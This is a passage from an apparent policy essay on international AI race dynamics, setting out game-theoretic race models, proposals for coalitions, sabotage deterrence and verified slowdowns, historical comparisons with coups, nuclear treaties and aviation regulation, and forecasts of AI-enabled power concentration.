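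A chain of plausible premises is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the five premises of the dependence argument had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17% (0.7⁵). The right figure could be higher because the premises are not independent: AI good enough to replace an army would probably also help a ruler get round the courts. Even without a reliable figure, the list of premises shows where safeguards could work and what evidence to look for. Historical records can help show whether rulers made concessions because they needed people. Experiments can test whether models refuse unlawful orders and whether auditors find planted loyalties, and purchasing records can partly show how fast armies and ministries are automating. The no-substitute premise is the hardest to check in advance, because it depends on how other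 people respond when someone tries to take power.

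## Game models of an AI race between states

A government deciding how fast its companies may build very capable AI has to guess what rival governments will do, and they have to guess what it will do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. To argue for an international policy, people using game theory list the players and their options, and give each player a payoff for every outcome, a number that represents how much the player wants it. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. If the equilibrium is bad for everyone, they propose a treaty, a threat or a technology that would change the payoffs. Anyone can check whether the equilibrium follows from the payoffs, and most of the disagreement is about what the payoffs are.

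### Two games

Suppose two states each choose between racing and pacing, where pacing means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State paces | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 in the first game, 5 in the second | 2 |

In the first game, a state that races alone gets a lead, but its rushed AI is more likely to go wrong, so its payoff is 3. If the rival paces with probability p, the average payoff is 4p for pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. Pacing is better when 4p > 2 + p, that is, when p is above two thirds. A state that is only 60% sure its rival will pace therefore does better on average by racing, even though both states would prefer that both paced. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's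 parable of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but each is tempted to leave and chase a hare.

Now suppose a lead in AI brings lasting military dominance, so that racing alone is worth 5. The expected value of racing is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pacing for every p. Each state does better by racing, even if it is certain that the other will pace. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

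The two games call for different policies. In the stag hunt the states lack only trust, so inspectors and a good hotline might be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is pacing doesn't help, because a state gets its highest payoff, 5, by racing while its rival paces. The states therefore need a penalty for racing. If a state that races alone has a chance q of suffering a penalty F, its expected payoff is 5 − qF, which is less than the 4 it gets when both pace if qF exceeds 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be worth more than 2. Even then, the penalty only turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the states still have to trust each other.

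More generally, if racing alone pays T, a state should pace when p exceeds 2/(6 − T). That is 67% when T is 3, 80% when T is 3.5 and 100% when T is 4. So the choice of policy depends on whether a lone winner does better than it would under mutual restraint. That can't be calculated from the model, because it depends on how often rushed AI escapes control, how long a lead lasts and what the people in charge want. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a similar table, shows that the table is a prisoner's dilemma, and warns that only the order of the numbers matters. It then disputes that order, arguing that racing makes disaster more likely, that the winner's prize may be smaller than it looks, and that a state that races gives its opponents a reason to race too.

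Two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. If one believes that racing alone has a payoff of 5, it will race whatever the other does. The other may believe the payoff is only 3, but once it sees that its rival will race, it should race too, since it would get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. One government with the more competitive belief is therefore enough to start a race. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered the September 2026 calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". US citizens may see the payoffs differently. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

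In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the real game is a stag hunt. They describe two races, one between companies and one between Washington and Beijing. American companies resist binding rules by saying that China would win, so ending the race between states would also remove the companies' best excuse. Landemore and Tang write that in both races a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their claim implies that T is below 4. It is plausible as a claim about the players' real interests, but the players act on what they believe their interests are, and Trump's answer suggests that he believes something else.

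### Models built for the AI race

The best-known formal model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each competitor has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so the competitor with the highest c − s wins. If there is a disaster, every competitor's payoff is zero.

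Suppose two players each have a capability equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each regards the other's safe victory as no better than a disaster. If both know the capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's best safety level is Δ. If it chose anything higher, the follower could cut its own safety far enough to win. The average gap between the two capabilities is one third, so disaster follows two times in three. If neither player knows any capability, including its own, each does best with a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman drew the same surprising conclusion from their model, that the danger grows as competitors know more about capabilities.

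Openness intended to calm a race could therefore make a close one more reckless if inspectors report how near each state is to very capable AI. Reporting only whether each state is keeping its safety promises might not have this effect, but the model does not include promises, so it cannot be used to test this. The model does support one argument for a large lead, because a leader that is further ahead has more room to take safety precautions, though it would still have to choose to take them.

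*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with two identical players. In a simplified version, the first AGI causes a catastrophe with probability r, whoever builds it, and the catastrophe does damage D to everyone. If W is the value of winning safely and L the value of losing to a safe rival, building first is worth (1 − r)W − rD and letting the rival build first is worth (1 − r)L − rD. The expected damage, rD, is the same in both cases, so racing is the better choice as long as W is greater than L, however large D is. This assumes that someone will build the system in any case. If both players could hold back, the expected damage would count only against building.

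The paper notes that its players cannot choose how much to invest in safety and that it leaves out companies and smaller states, but it predicts that the cancellation would still occur with more players. It also describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which differences in safety give the player with the safer system an extra reason to be first. Critics often accuse AI companies of this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

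Pausing can be in a state's own interest under other assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Its four variables are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build it. The model gives thresholds of harm at which different strategies become worthwhile. These thresholds can exist only if a state's choice changes the risk of catastrophe, and the cancellation argument assumes that it doesn't.

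*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows most clearly the danger of assuming the conclusion. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, each state cuts it to the minimum, and the world ends up with less safety work than would be best for everyone. But this definition of security leaves out catastrophe, so states gain nothing from safety by assumption. And if safety work made AI more useful, perhaps because generals will not deploy a system they cannot trust, states would have an incentive to do more of it.

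### A coalition that stays ahead

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up AI quickly and deny chips to adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported them, until even their worst adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain. In game terms, the democracies would win the race and then leave other states with no reason to keep racing.

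Amodei's 2026 version keeps the lead and the chip controls. His June essay adds common testing standards and a mutual defence arrangement covering cyberdefence, drones and shared intelligence, with each member keeping full authority over its own affairs. He compares a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. By September he had dropped speed from the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants democracies to limit the rate of progress and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify it. He still wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

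The strategy works only if the coalition holds its lead, uses part of that lead to work on safety and keeps control of what it builds. Anthropic's stake in the strategy goes beyond chip controls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety group at MIT, attacked the 2024 version in *The Hopium Wars*. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage over its rival, but he thinks both countries would suffer enormous losses whichever built AGI first. His claim implies a third game, in which any racing leaves both states with 0 while mutual pacing still gives each 4. A state in this game never gains by racing, even if it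 expects its rival to race, so it needs no assurance about the rival's plans as long as it believes Tegmark is right. In line with this, he proposes that each country adopt safety standards for its own sake, press ahead with "tool AI" that people can control, and forbid AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees of safety.

A reader replied that the main question is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right, because someone who gives a lasting dictatorship a 50% chance and loss of control 10% will accept risks that someone with the figures reversed would consider reckless. In his November essay, Amodei replies that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully people build AI. He considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. His slower plan addresses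 much of Tegmark's 2024 attack, which was on scaling quickly, but not Tegmark's claim that nobody knows how to control the result.

Critics also question what a lead would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities count, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic holds that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed once the United States has secured its advantage in computing power. A weaker rival may have more reason to negotiate, but it may also have more reason to build its own supply chain, as China has been doing, or to strike before the gap widens. Current Affairs objects to sorting states into good democracies and bad autocracies. The June essay partly answers this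 objection by requiring coalition members to reject AI-powered repression, but it names no one who could enforce the rule against the strongest member.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Another strategy is based on striking before the gap widens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with espionage and cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. Fear of this would hold every state back, as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

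The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing only if rivals would notice the project in time and could disable it, the racing state believes they would do so, and the attack would not set off something worse. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the detection requirement looks easy to meet. A secret race yields 5 if it succeeds. If sabotage would reduce this to 0 and the chance of detection is q, the expected payoff from racing is 5(1 − q), which is less than the 4 from mutual pacing once q exceeds 20%.

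Critics doubt that rivals could detect even that much. Unlike a missile launch, a breakthrough in training methods might look like ordinary research, and a state could spread a training run over several sites. An attack might also come too late if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, or achieve little if copies of the model were stored elsewhere. A nervous government could bomb a commercial data centre on weak evidence. Defenders reply that the largest training runs need enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and thousands of staff, all of which spies can watch.

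Escalation is the harder problem. If a state discovers that its rival is racing, doing nothing is worth 0. An attack restores mutual pacing, worth 4, unless it starts a war, worth −10, which happens with probability w. Attacking is then worth 4 − 14w, so it makes sense only if w is below about 29%. If both states have nuclear weapons and war is worth −100, the limit falls to about 4%. The rival can do the same calculation and may conclude that the threat to attack is a bluff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures lower the risk of a wider war, but they require two hostile governments to agree on what counts as a forbidden project, and that agreement would already provide much of what a slowdown treaty needs.

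### A verified slowdown

A treaty would replace the threat of sabotage with inspection. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. They write that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are a start, but that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they use. Their preferred witness is a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states.

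Inspection can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the game repeats. A state that breaks the agreement gets 5 instead of 4 in the current round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later one, because its rival stops pacing too. It therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. Frequent inspections shorten the rounds, which reduces the gain from cheating. But if a state could win a permanent lead with one secret sprint, its rival would have no later round in which to punish it. This is why doubts about verification matter more for AI than for most treaties. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity that a data centre draws, but they would find few traces of a better training method.

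The United States and China could begin with steps much smaller than a full treaty. Amodei's November essay mentions a White House plan for an incident-reporting hotline with China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want governments to develop verification technology now so that slowing down is an option. They also want a larger US lead, to allow more time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations.

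*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) starts from the premise that China may refuse a deal that preserves this lead. Suppose mutual pacing would leave China permanently second and so give it a payoff of only 2, with its other payoffs as in the stag hunt. Racing would then give China a higher payoff whatever the United States did. Salib wants the United States to threaten throttling to bring China into a mutual deal. If throttling cut China's payoff from racing to 1 in every case, China would do better to pace once it was more than 50% sure that the United States would too. A better offer could have the same effect by raising China's payoff from pacing.

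Both approaches involve trade in chips, on which American policy is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining over export controls and enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between. Amodei wants to negotiate on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out one obvious concession. China can also apply pressure because, as NDTV notes, American industry depends on Chinese rare earths and data centre components.

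Chinese critics see a slowdown on these terms as another way to keep China behind. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. A Fudan University centre has examined the commercial and political interests behind the June essay. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that AI beyond anyone's control would endanger China too, but this doesn't address the complaint that China would stay in second place.

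The United States might not need an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese companies learn from American models and published methods, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. In the stag hunt, this would mean a higher payoff for pacing alone. Raising that payoff from 0 to 1 lowers how confident a state must be that its rival will pace from two thirds to one half, and if the payoff is above 2, the state should pace whatever its rival does. The conclusion depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American work, and China would have a strong reason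 to become less dependent on that work once American companies slowed down.

### Joint governance and the countries outside

Several elected governments could also stop competing with one another by running frontier AI together. In a CBS interview in September 2026, Amodei said that one government could abuse the technology just as easily as one company, and suggested oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments. He expected this to take years. Forethought has proposed a much more detailed version, a nine-country project with weighted votes and shared kill switches.

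In a game model, a joint project merges several players into one. Its members no longer need to cut safety to beat each other, and the project may have a larger lead, which would give it more time for caution. But the plan assumes that the leading member will give up its chance to race alone, and a country that expects to win has the least reason to do that. The plan also concentrates the technology in one project, where a successful plot would do more damage than in any single company. Forethought's safeguards against a seizure of power protect members from one another, but a country outside the project would still face a single, stronger competitor and might race harder.

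Most of the world would be outside the coalition. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance must extend beyond the coalition's members. The institute proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on experience with arms control, and wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Amodei would admit other states once they met standards written by the existing members, whereas a UN body would give them a say from the beginning. But a UN body could do little to restrict American or Chinese models unless Washington and Beijing allowed inspectors into their data centres.

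## Historical comparisons

The payoffs in a game model are judgements, which people usually defend by pointing to history. They cite coups and uprisings to support claims about rulers and their subordinates, nuclear arms control to support hopes for a treaty, and aviation and medicine to support mandatory testing.

### Coups

The dependence argument assumes that a ruler needs the work of many people and that those people sometimes refuse. Coups are a natural test of both assumptions. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define an attempt as an open, illegal effort by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the chief executive, and a success as one where the plotters hold power for seven days. By this definition, the 1991 Soviet coup failed because the plotters deposed Mikhail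 Gorbachev for only three days.

Some of the failed coups fit the argument well. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the army. But the evidence is partly circular, because a coup succeeds more or less by definition when enough armed people go along with it, and enough did in 227 cases. Soldiers have checked rulers, but they have also endangered democracy, as when Chile's army overthrew the elected government in 1973. An automated army that obeyed only lawful orders would remove that older danger.

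Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups, in which a leader in office acts illegally against a parliament, a court or an election to keep or expand power. Self-coups are the closest precedent for a head of state who uses AI to escape legal limits. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists writing in Asia Times in December 2024, count 46 attempts by elected leaders since 1945, about a third of them in the previous decade. More than four in five succeeded. Most failures came when military and party elites defected. That month President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and tried to use troops to shut down the National Assembly. All 190 members present, including 18 from his own party, voted to end martial law, which lasted only a few hours.

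Neither success rate shows how much refusal protects a country, because plotters and leaders choose when to try. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that people stage a coup only when they have reason to expect success, since failure can mean prison, exile or death. Suppose 100 leaders want to shut down their parliaments. If soldiers often refuse such orders, perhaps ten leaders try and eight succeed. If soldiers seldom refuse, perhaps fifty try and forty succeed. The success rate is 80% in both cases, but there are five times as many seizures of power in the second.

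The same source compares 491 coup attempts since 1950 with more than 12,000 country-years, which gives roughly a 4% chance of an attempt per country per year and a 2% chance of a successful one. But these averages are a poor guide to the risk in countries that host frontier developers. Africa and the Americas account for 68% of the attempts Powell and Thyne recorded, and Europe for less than 3%.

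### Uprisings

Uprisings provide further evidence on the same premises. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to replace a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The finding relevant to the dependence argument is that, among campaigns that governments met with violence, the chances of success more than quadrupled when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale.

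Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections at any point up to the end of a campaign, so some soldiers may have deserted a ruler who was already losing. They call their causal claims tentative. They had also predicted that nonviolence would make defections more likely, but found no significant effect. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians may have changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. If so, a ruler who automated only the army could still face refusal from these groups.

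The headline comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns is now seriously disputed. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran the eight main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). He found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign to the data would, on average, overturn the main result. The data probably omit some, because a peaceful movement that police crush in its first week rarely makes the international news, while a failed armed revolt often does. Dworschak cites an earlier search that found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

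Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, add that the book misreported some results. They conclude that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for nonviolence, nor do they show that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. They call the evidence "surprisingly strong" in the title of an August 2026 working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*.

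Including the missing campaigns would probably make the link between defections and success look stronger. A movement that police crush in a week has won over few soldiers, so such cases would add failures without defections. This objection is therefore less of a problem for the finding on defections than for the more famous finding.

Refusal may be becoming less effective even without very capable AI. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, citing Chenoweth's work, reports that just under 34% of nonviolent revolutions have succeeded since 2010, but the two figures measure different things. Rulers can also replace unreliable subordinates with outsiders. Niger's General Abdourahamane Tiani survived a coup attempt in August 2026 and relied on Russia's Africa Corps to suppress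 the plotters, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*. Unlike obedient machines, though, foreign troops can go home or demand more money.

The historical evidence gives fair support to the premises that rulers need armed subordinates and that those subordinates sometimes refuse orders. None of the rulers had an automated army, so the evidence cannot show whether AI would obey or whether other checks would make up for the loss of human refusal.

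### Nuclear restraint

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production. The authority could inspect any country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent, which it never received, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

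Amodei's coalition follows a similar sequence, in which the leading states write the rules, keep their lead, and admit others who comply. The Baruch Plan suggests that the state in second place may reject such an offer. It is only one case, though, and Stalin was already building a bomb. He might have rejected any plan that brought inspectors into Soviet factories, regardless of the order of the steps.

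In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and a warning like this can prompt people to prevent the outcome. The lower number therefore doesn't mean he was simply wrong.

The main effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. The five that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members were to share in civil nuclear technology. About 190 states joined. Of the four other countries that now have nuclear weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

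If members of a nuclear weapons treaty build the bomb less often than non-members, the difference might reflect who chose to sign. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 want nuclear weapons. The other 80 sign the treaty, the 20 stay out, and ten of those build a bomb. Half of the non-members and none of the members now have the bomb, although the treaty changed no state's behaviour.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used states' records on treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments, and tried to account for that willingness when comparing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Sceptics can reply that a government's record on treaties is a rough guide to how badly it wants a bomb. The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that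 if the treaty itself prevented proliferation, someone should be able to name a country that held back because of it, and that none came to mind.

When a country forgoes nuclear weapons, there is often a possible explanation other than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to drop their weapons programmes. Supporters of the treaty can answer that inspections and a legal promise made such pressure easier to apply, so the treaty deserves some of the credit. It may also have restrained non-members, who have less reason to build a bomb if their neighbours have promised not to. Comparing members with non-members would miss that benefit.

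Scholars largely agree on which countries have nuclear weapons and when they got them, but after half a century they still disagree about what would have happened without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers studying an AI treaty would face the same problem, and they might also disagree about whether anyone had built a system the treaty prohibited.

### Aircraft and drugs

Amodei compares frontier models to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which modern economies need and which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He limits the comparison to "the current stage", but does not ask why aviation regulation succeeded.

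Flying became safer largely because investigators found out why aircraft crashed. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it, imitating thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Designers everywhere could use the result. In the United States, a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA. Accident investigators later got a body separate from the regulator, so they can criticise the regulator. Airlines also fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so the lesson of one crash applies to thousands of similar machines.

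| What helped aviation | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Repeated accidents, each limited in size | Some serious incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but the worst feared disasters might leave no chance to learn |
| Independent investigators who publish the cause | Companies have much more say over who examines an incident and what the public learns |
| Designs that stay in use for decades | New models replace old ones within months |
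| Agreed tests of strength and reliability | No agreed measure of loss of control |

AI has a little of the first condition and not much of the others. Mandatory incident reports would help with the second. The third is harder to meet because a fault that evaluators find in one model may be absent from its successor, which may have new faults.

Aviation also shows how certification can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Amodei would let a government agency or government-authorised private organisations evaluate models. Either could end up depending on the developer's engineers, who know the system best.

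Drug regulation grew out of disasters too. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, later refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. In countries that had allowed it, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, which gave Americans rare evidence of what a refusal had prevented. If one country blocked an AI model and another released it, people might learn as much, but the harm could also spread to the country that blocked it.

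Amodei finds drug regulation too slow for the medicines he hopes AI will produce. The process typically takes seven or eight years, partly, he writes, because regulators assume that drug candidates often don't work and are often unsafe. He wants more caution about AI than about its products. But if regulators reviewed frontier models with the same assumptions and at the same speed, each model would be obsolete before they approved it.

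The comparison with aircraft also suits Anthropic commercially, because it presents frontier models as essential products that a company may sell after passing the tests. Nobody would describe weapons-grade nuclear material that way, and he thinks later AI may resemble that material more closely.

### Choosing the comparison

Even a narrow question, such as how often illegal seizures of power succeed, can have several historical answers. The success rate is about 50% in Powell and Thyne's data and more than 80% for Chin and Wright's self-coups. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945, so its rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. An author who looks at these figures before choosing a definition can pick whichever suits the argument. The figures can also change. Powell and Thyne announced in August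 2026 that they would soon make substantial revisions to their data.

The choice of historical comparison matters especially for policy, because each comparison suggests a remedy. Comparing AI with aircraft suggests a licensing agency, and comparing it with nuclear material suggests a treaty or a ban. Naam compares AI with the printing press and wants many competing systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electric motors and expect society to have time to adapt. Their recommendations roughly match their comparisons, and it is hard to tell whether the comparison or the recommendation came first.

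One way to limit selective use of historical cases is to define the comparison class, meaning the full set of past cases that count, before looking at how they turned out. For mandatory testing, the class might be every technology that can kill many people and that American companies may not sell or operate without federal approval. It would include aircraft and drugs, but also nuclear reactors, which an argument citing only aircraft would leave out. Commercial reactors have killed very few Americans, but utilities ordered hardly any new ones for decades after the late 1970s, and people still argue about how much of that was due to regulation.

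AI differs from aviation in ways that affect how much testing can achieve. Testing will probably do less for AI than for aircraft because models change faster and regulators cannot recall published weights the way they can ground a fleet. The possibility of an irrecoverable disaster makes advance testing more valuable, but it also means that regulators cannot rely on learning what to test for from accidents, as aviation regulators did. However, evaluators can cheaply run a model through thousands of trials, which nobody can do with an airliner. On balance, aviation's safety record looks more like an upper limit on what testing could achieve for AI than a forecast.

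## Forecasts, expert panels and crisis exercises

No ruler has yet had an automated army, so any estimate of how likely an AI-enabled seizure of power is must rely on judgement. Researchers collect such judgements by asking forecasters for probabilities, surveying expert panels, or having people act out a crisis.

### A 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a forecast by a writer who posts as nonplus, appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

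| Who takes control | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Any group of fewer than 25 people | About 23% |
| A group that includes a head of government | More than half of that 23% |
| An AI company leader without a head of government | About 8% |

The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government rank lower, mainly because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them. Tom Davidson of Forethought similarly thinks, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that mature democracies are fairly safe from military coups but less safe from elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time, as in Venezuela and Hungary. The record of self-coups gives this ranking some support, but the two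 views are not independent, because both come from people connected with the same organisation.

The ranking matters more for policy than the total. If the routes don't overlap, a safeguard that halved the risk from company leaders would cut the total from 23% to 19%, while one that halved the risk from heads of government would cut it to about 16 or 17%. Reducing the risk from the two largest routes also requires different policies, which may conflict. Chip controls and a faster American programme might stop an autocracy from overtaking the democracies, but they could also leave a president and one favoured company further ahead of everyone else at home.

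The 23% from nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so quoting it without those assumptions overstates the claim. For someone who gives superintelligence this century a 60% chance, and solved alignment a 50% chance if it comes, the estimate adds only 0.6 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 7%, to an overall forecast. That forecast should also include the chance that a small group takes control with weaker AI.

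nonplus says openly that the ranges are wide and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model of this kind can keep someone's beliefs consistent with one another, but it can't make the inputs any more accurate, and small errors in the inputs can grow. Take an invented chain of five steps, all of which must happen. A leader gets sole use of the best AI, decides to seize power with it, finds that it obeys, escapes notice until too late, and then keeps control. If each step has a 75% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 24% chance (0.75⁵). At 65% per step the answer is 12%, and at 85% it is 44%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether 65% or 85% was the better guess for any of these steps, and a forecaster with a gloomy temperament will probably err in the same direction on all five.

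The number of steps also affects the answer. If someone split each of the five steps in two, the answer would stay at 24% if each half were given about 87%. But 80% also feels like a cautious figure for "probably", and ten steps at 80% give only 11%. Listing more routes raises the total, since each one adds a little.

A range from 12% to 44% may be too wide for some decisions but not others. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, which is 1.2 percentage points at the low end and 4.4 at the high end. If a one-point reduction is enough to justify the safeguard, a government should adopt it either way. If only a three-point reduction would justify it, the government needs to know which end is nearer the truth, and the forecast doesn't provide that information.

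*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a quite different forecast, with a probability of more than 50% that the current course leads by default to stable autocracy. It bases this on a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. It also says the forecast will probably be wrong in specific ways and asks readers to attack the model's assumptions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an autocracy can have more than 25 people in charge and the assumptions differ. Nobody has a way to check which forecast is closer.

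Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reissued in 2026, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can use past cases, as an insurer uses the accidents of similar drivers, or a tested theory, as an astronomer does to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. The third way is personal judgement, which a sceptic has no particular reason to share. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state owes people an explanation when it restricts them, for example by stopping a company from publishing a model, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one.

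Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of the probability of human extinction, for which there are no past cases. Power concentration is somewhat easier to forecast, because coups and self-coups have happened hundreds of times and scholars know something about why they succeed. But much of the uncertainty is about how soon AI could replace soldiers, and those cases offer little evidence on that. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a long-running panel of AI forecasters. But a government that ignores every estimate still has to decide what to do, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were small. Their argument is stronger against quoting 23% as a finding than against listing the routes and asking which safeguards would block them.

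### A panel on European AI policy

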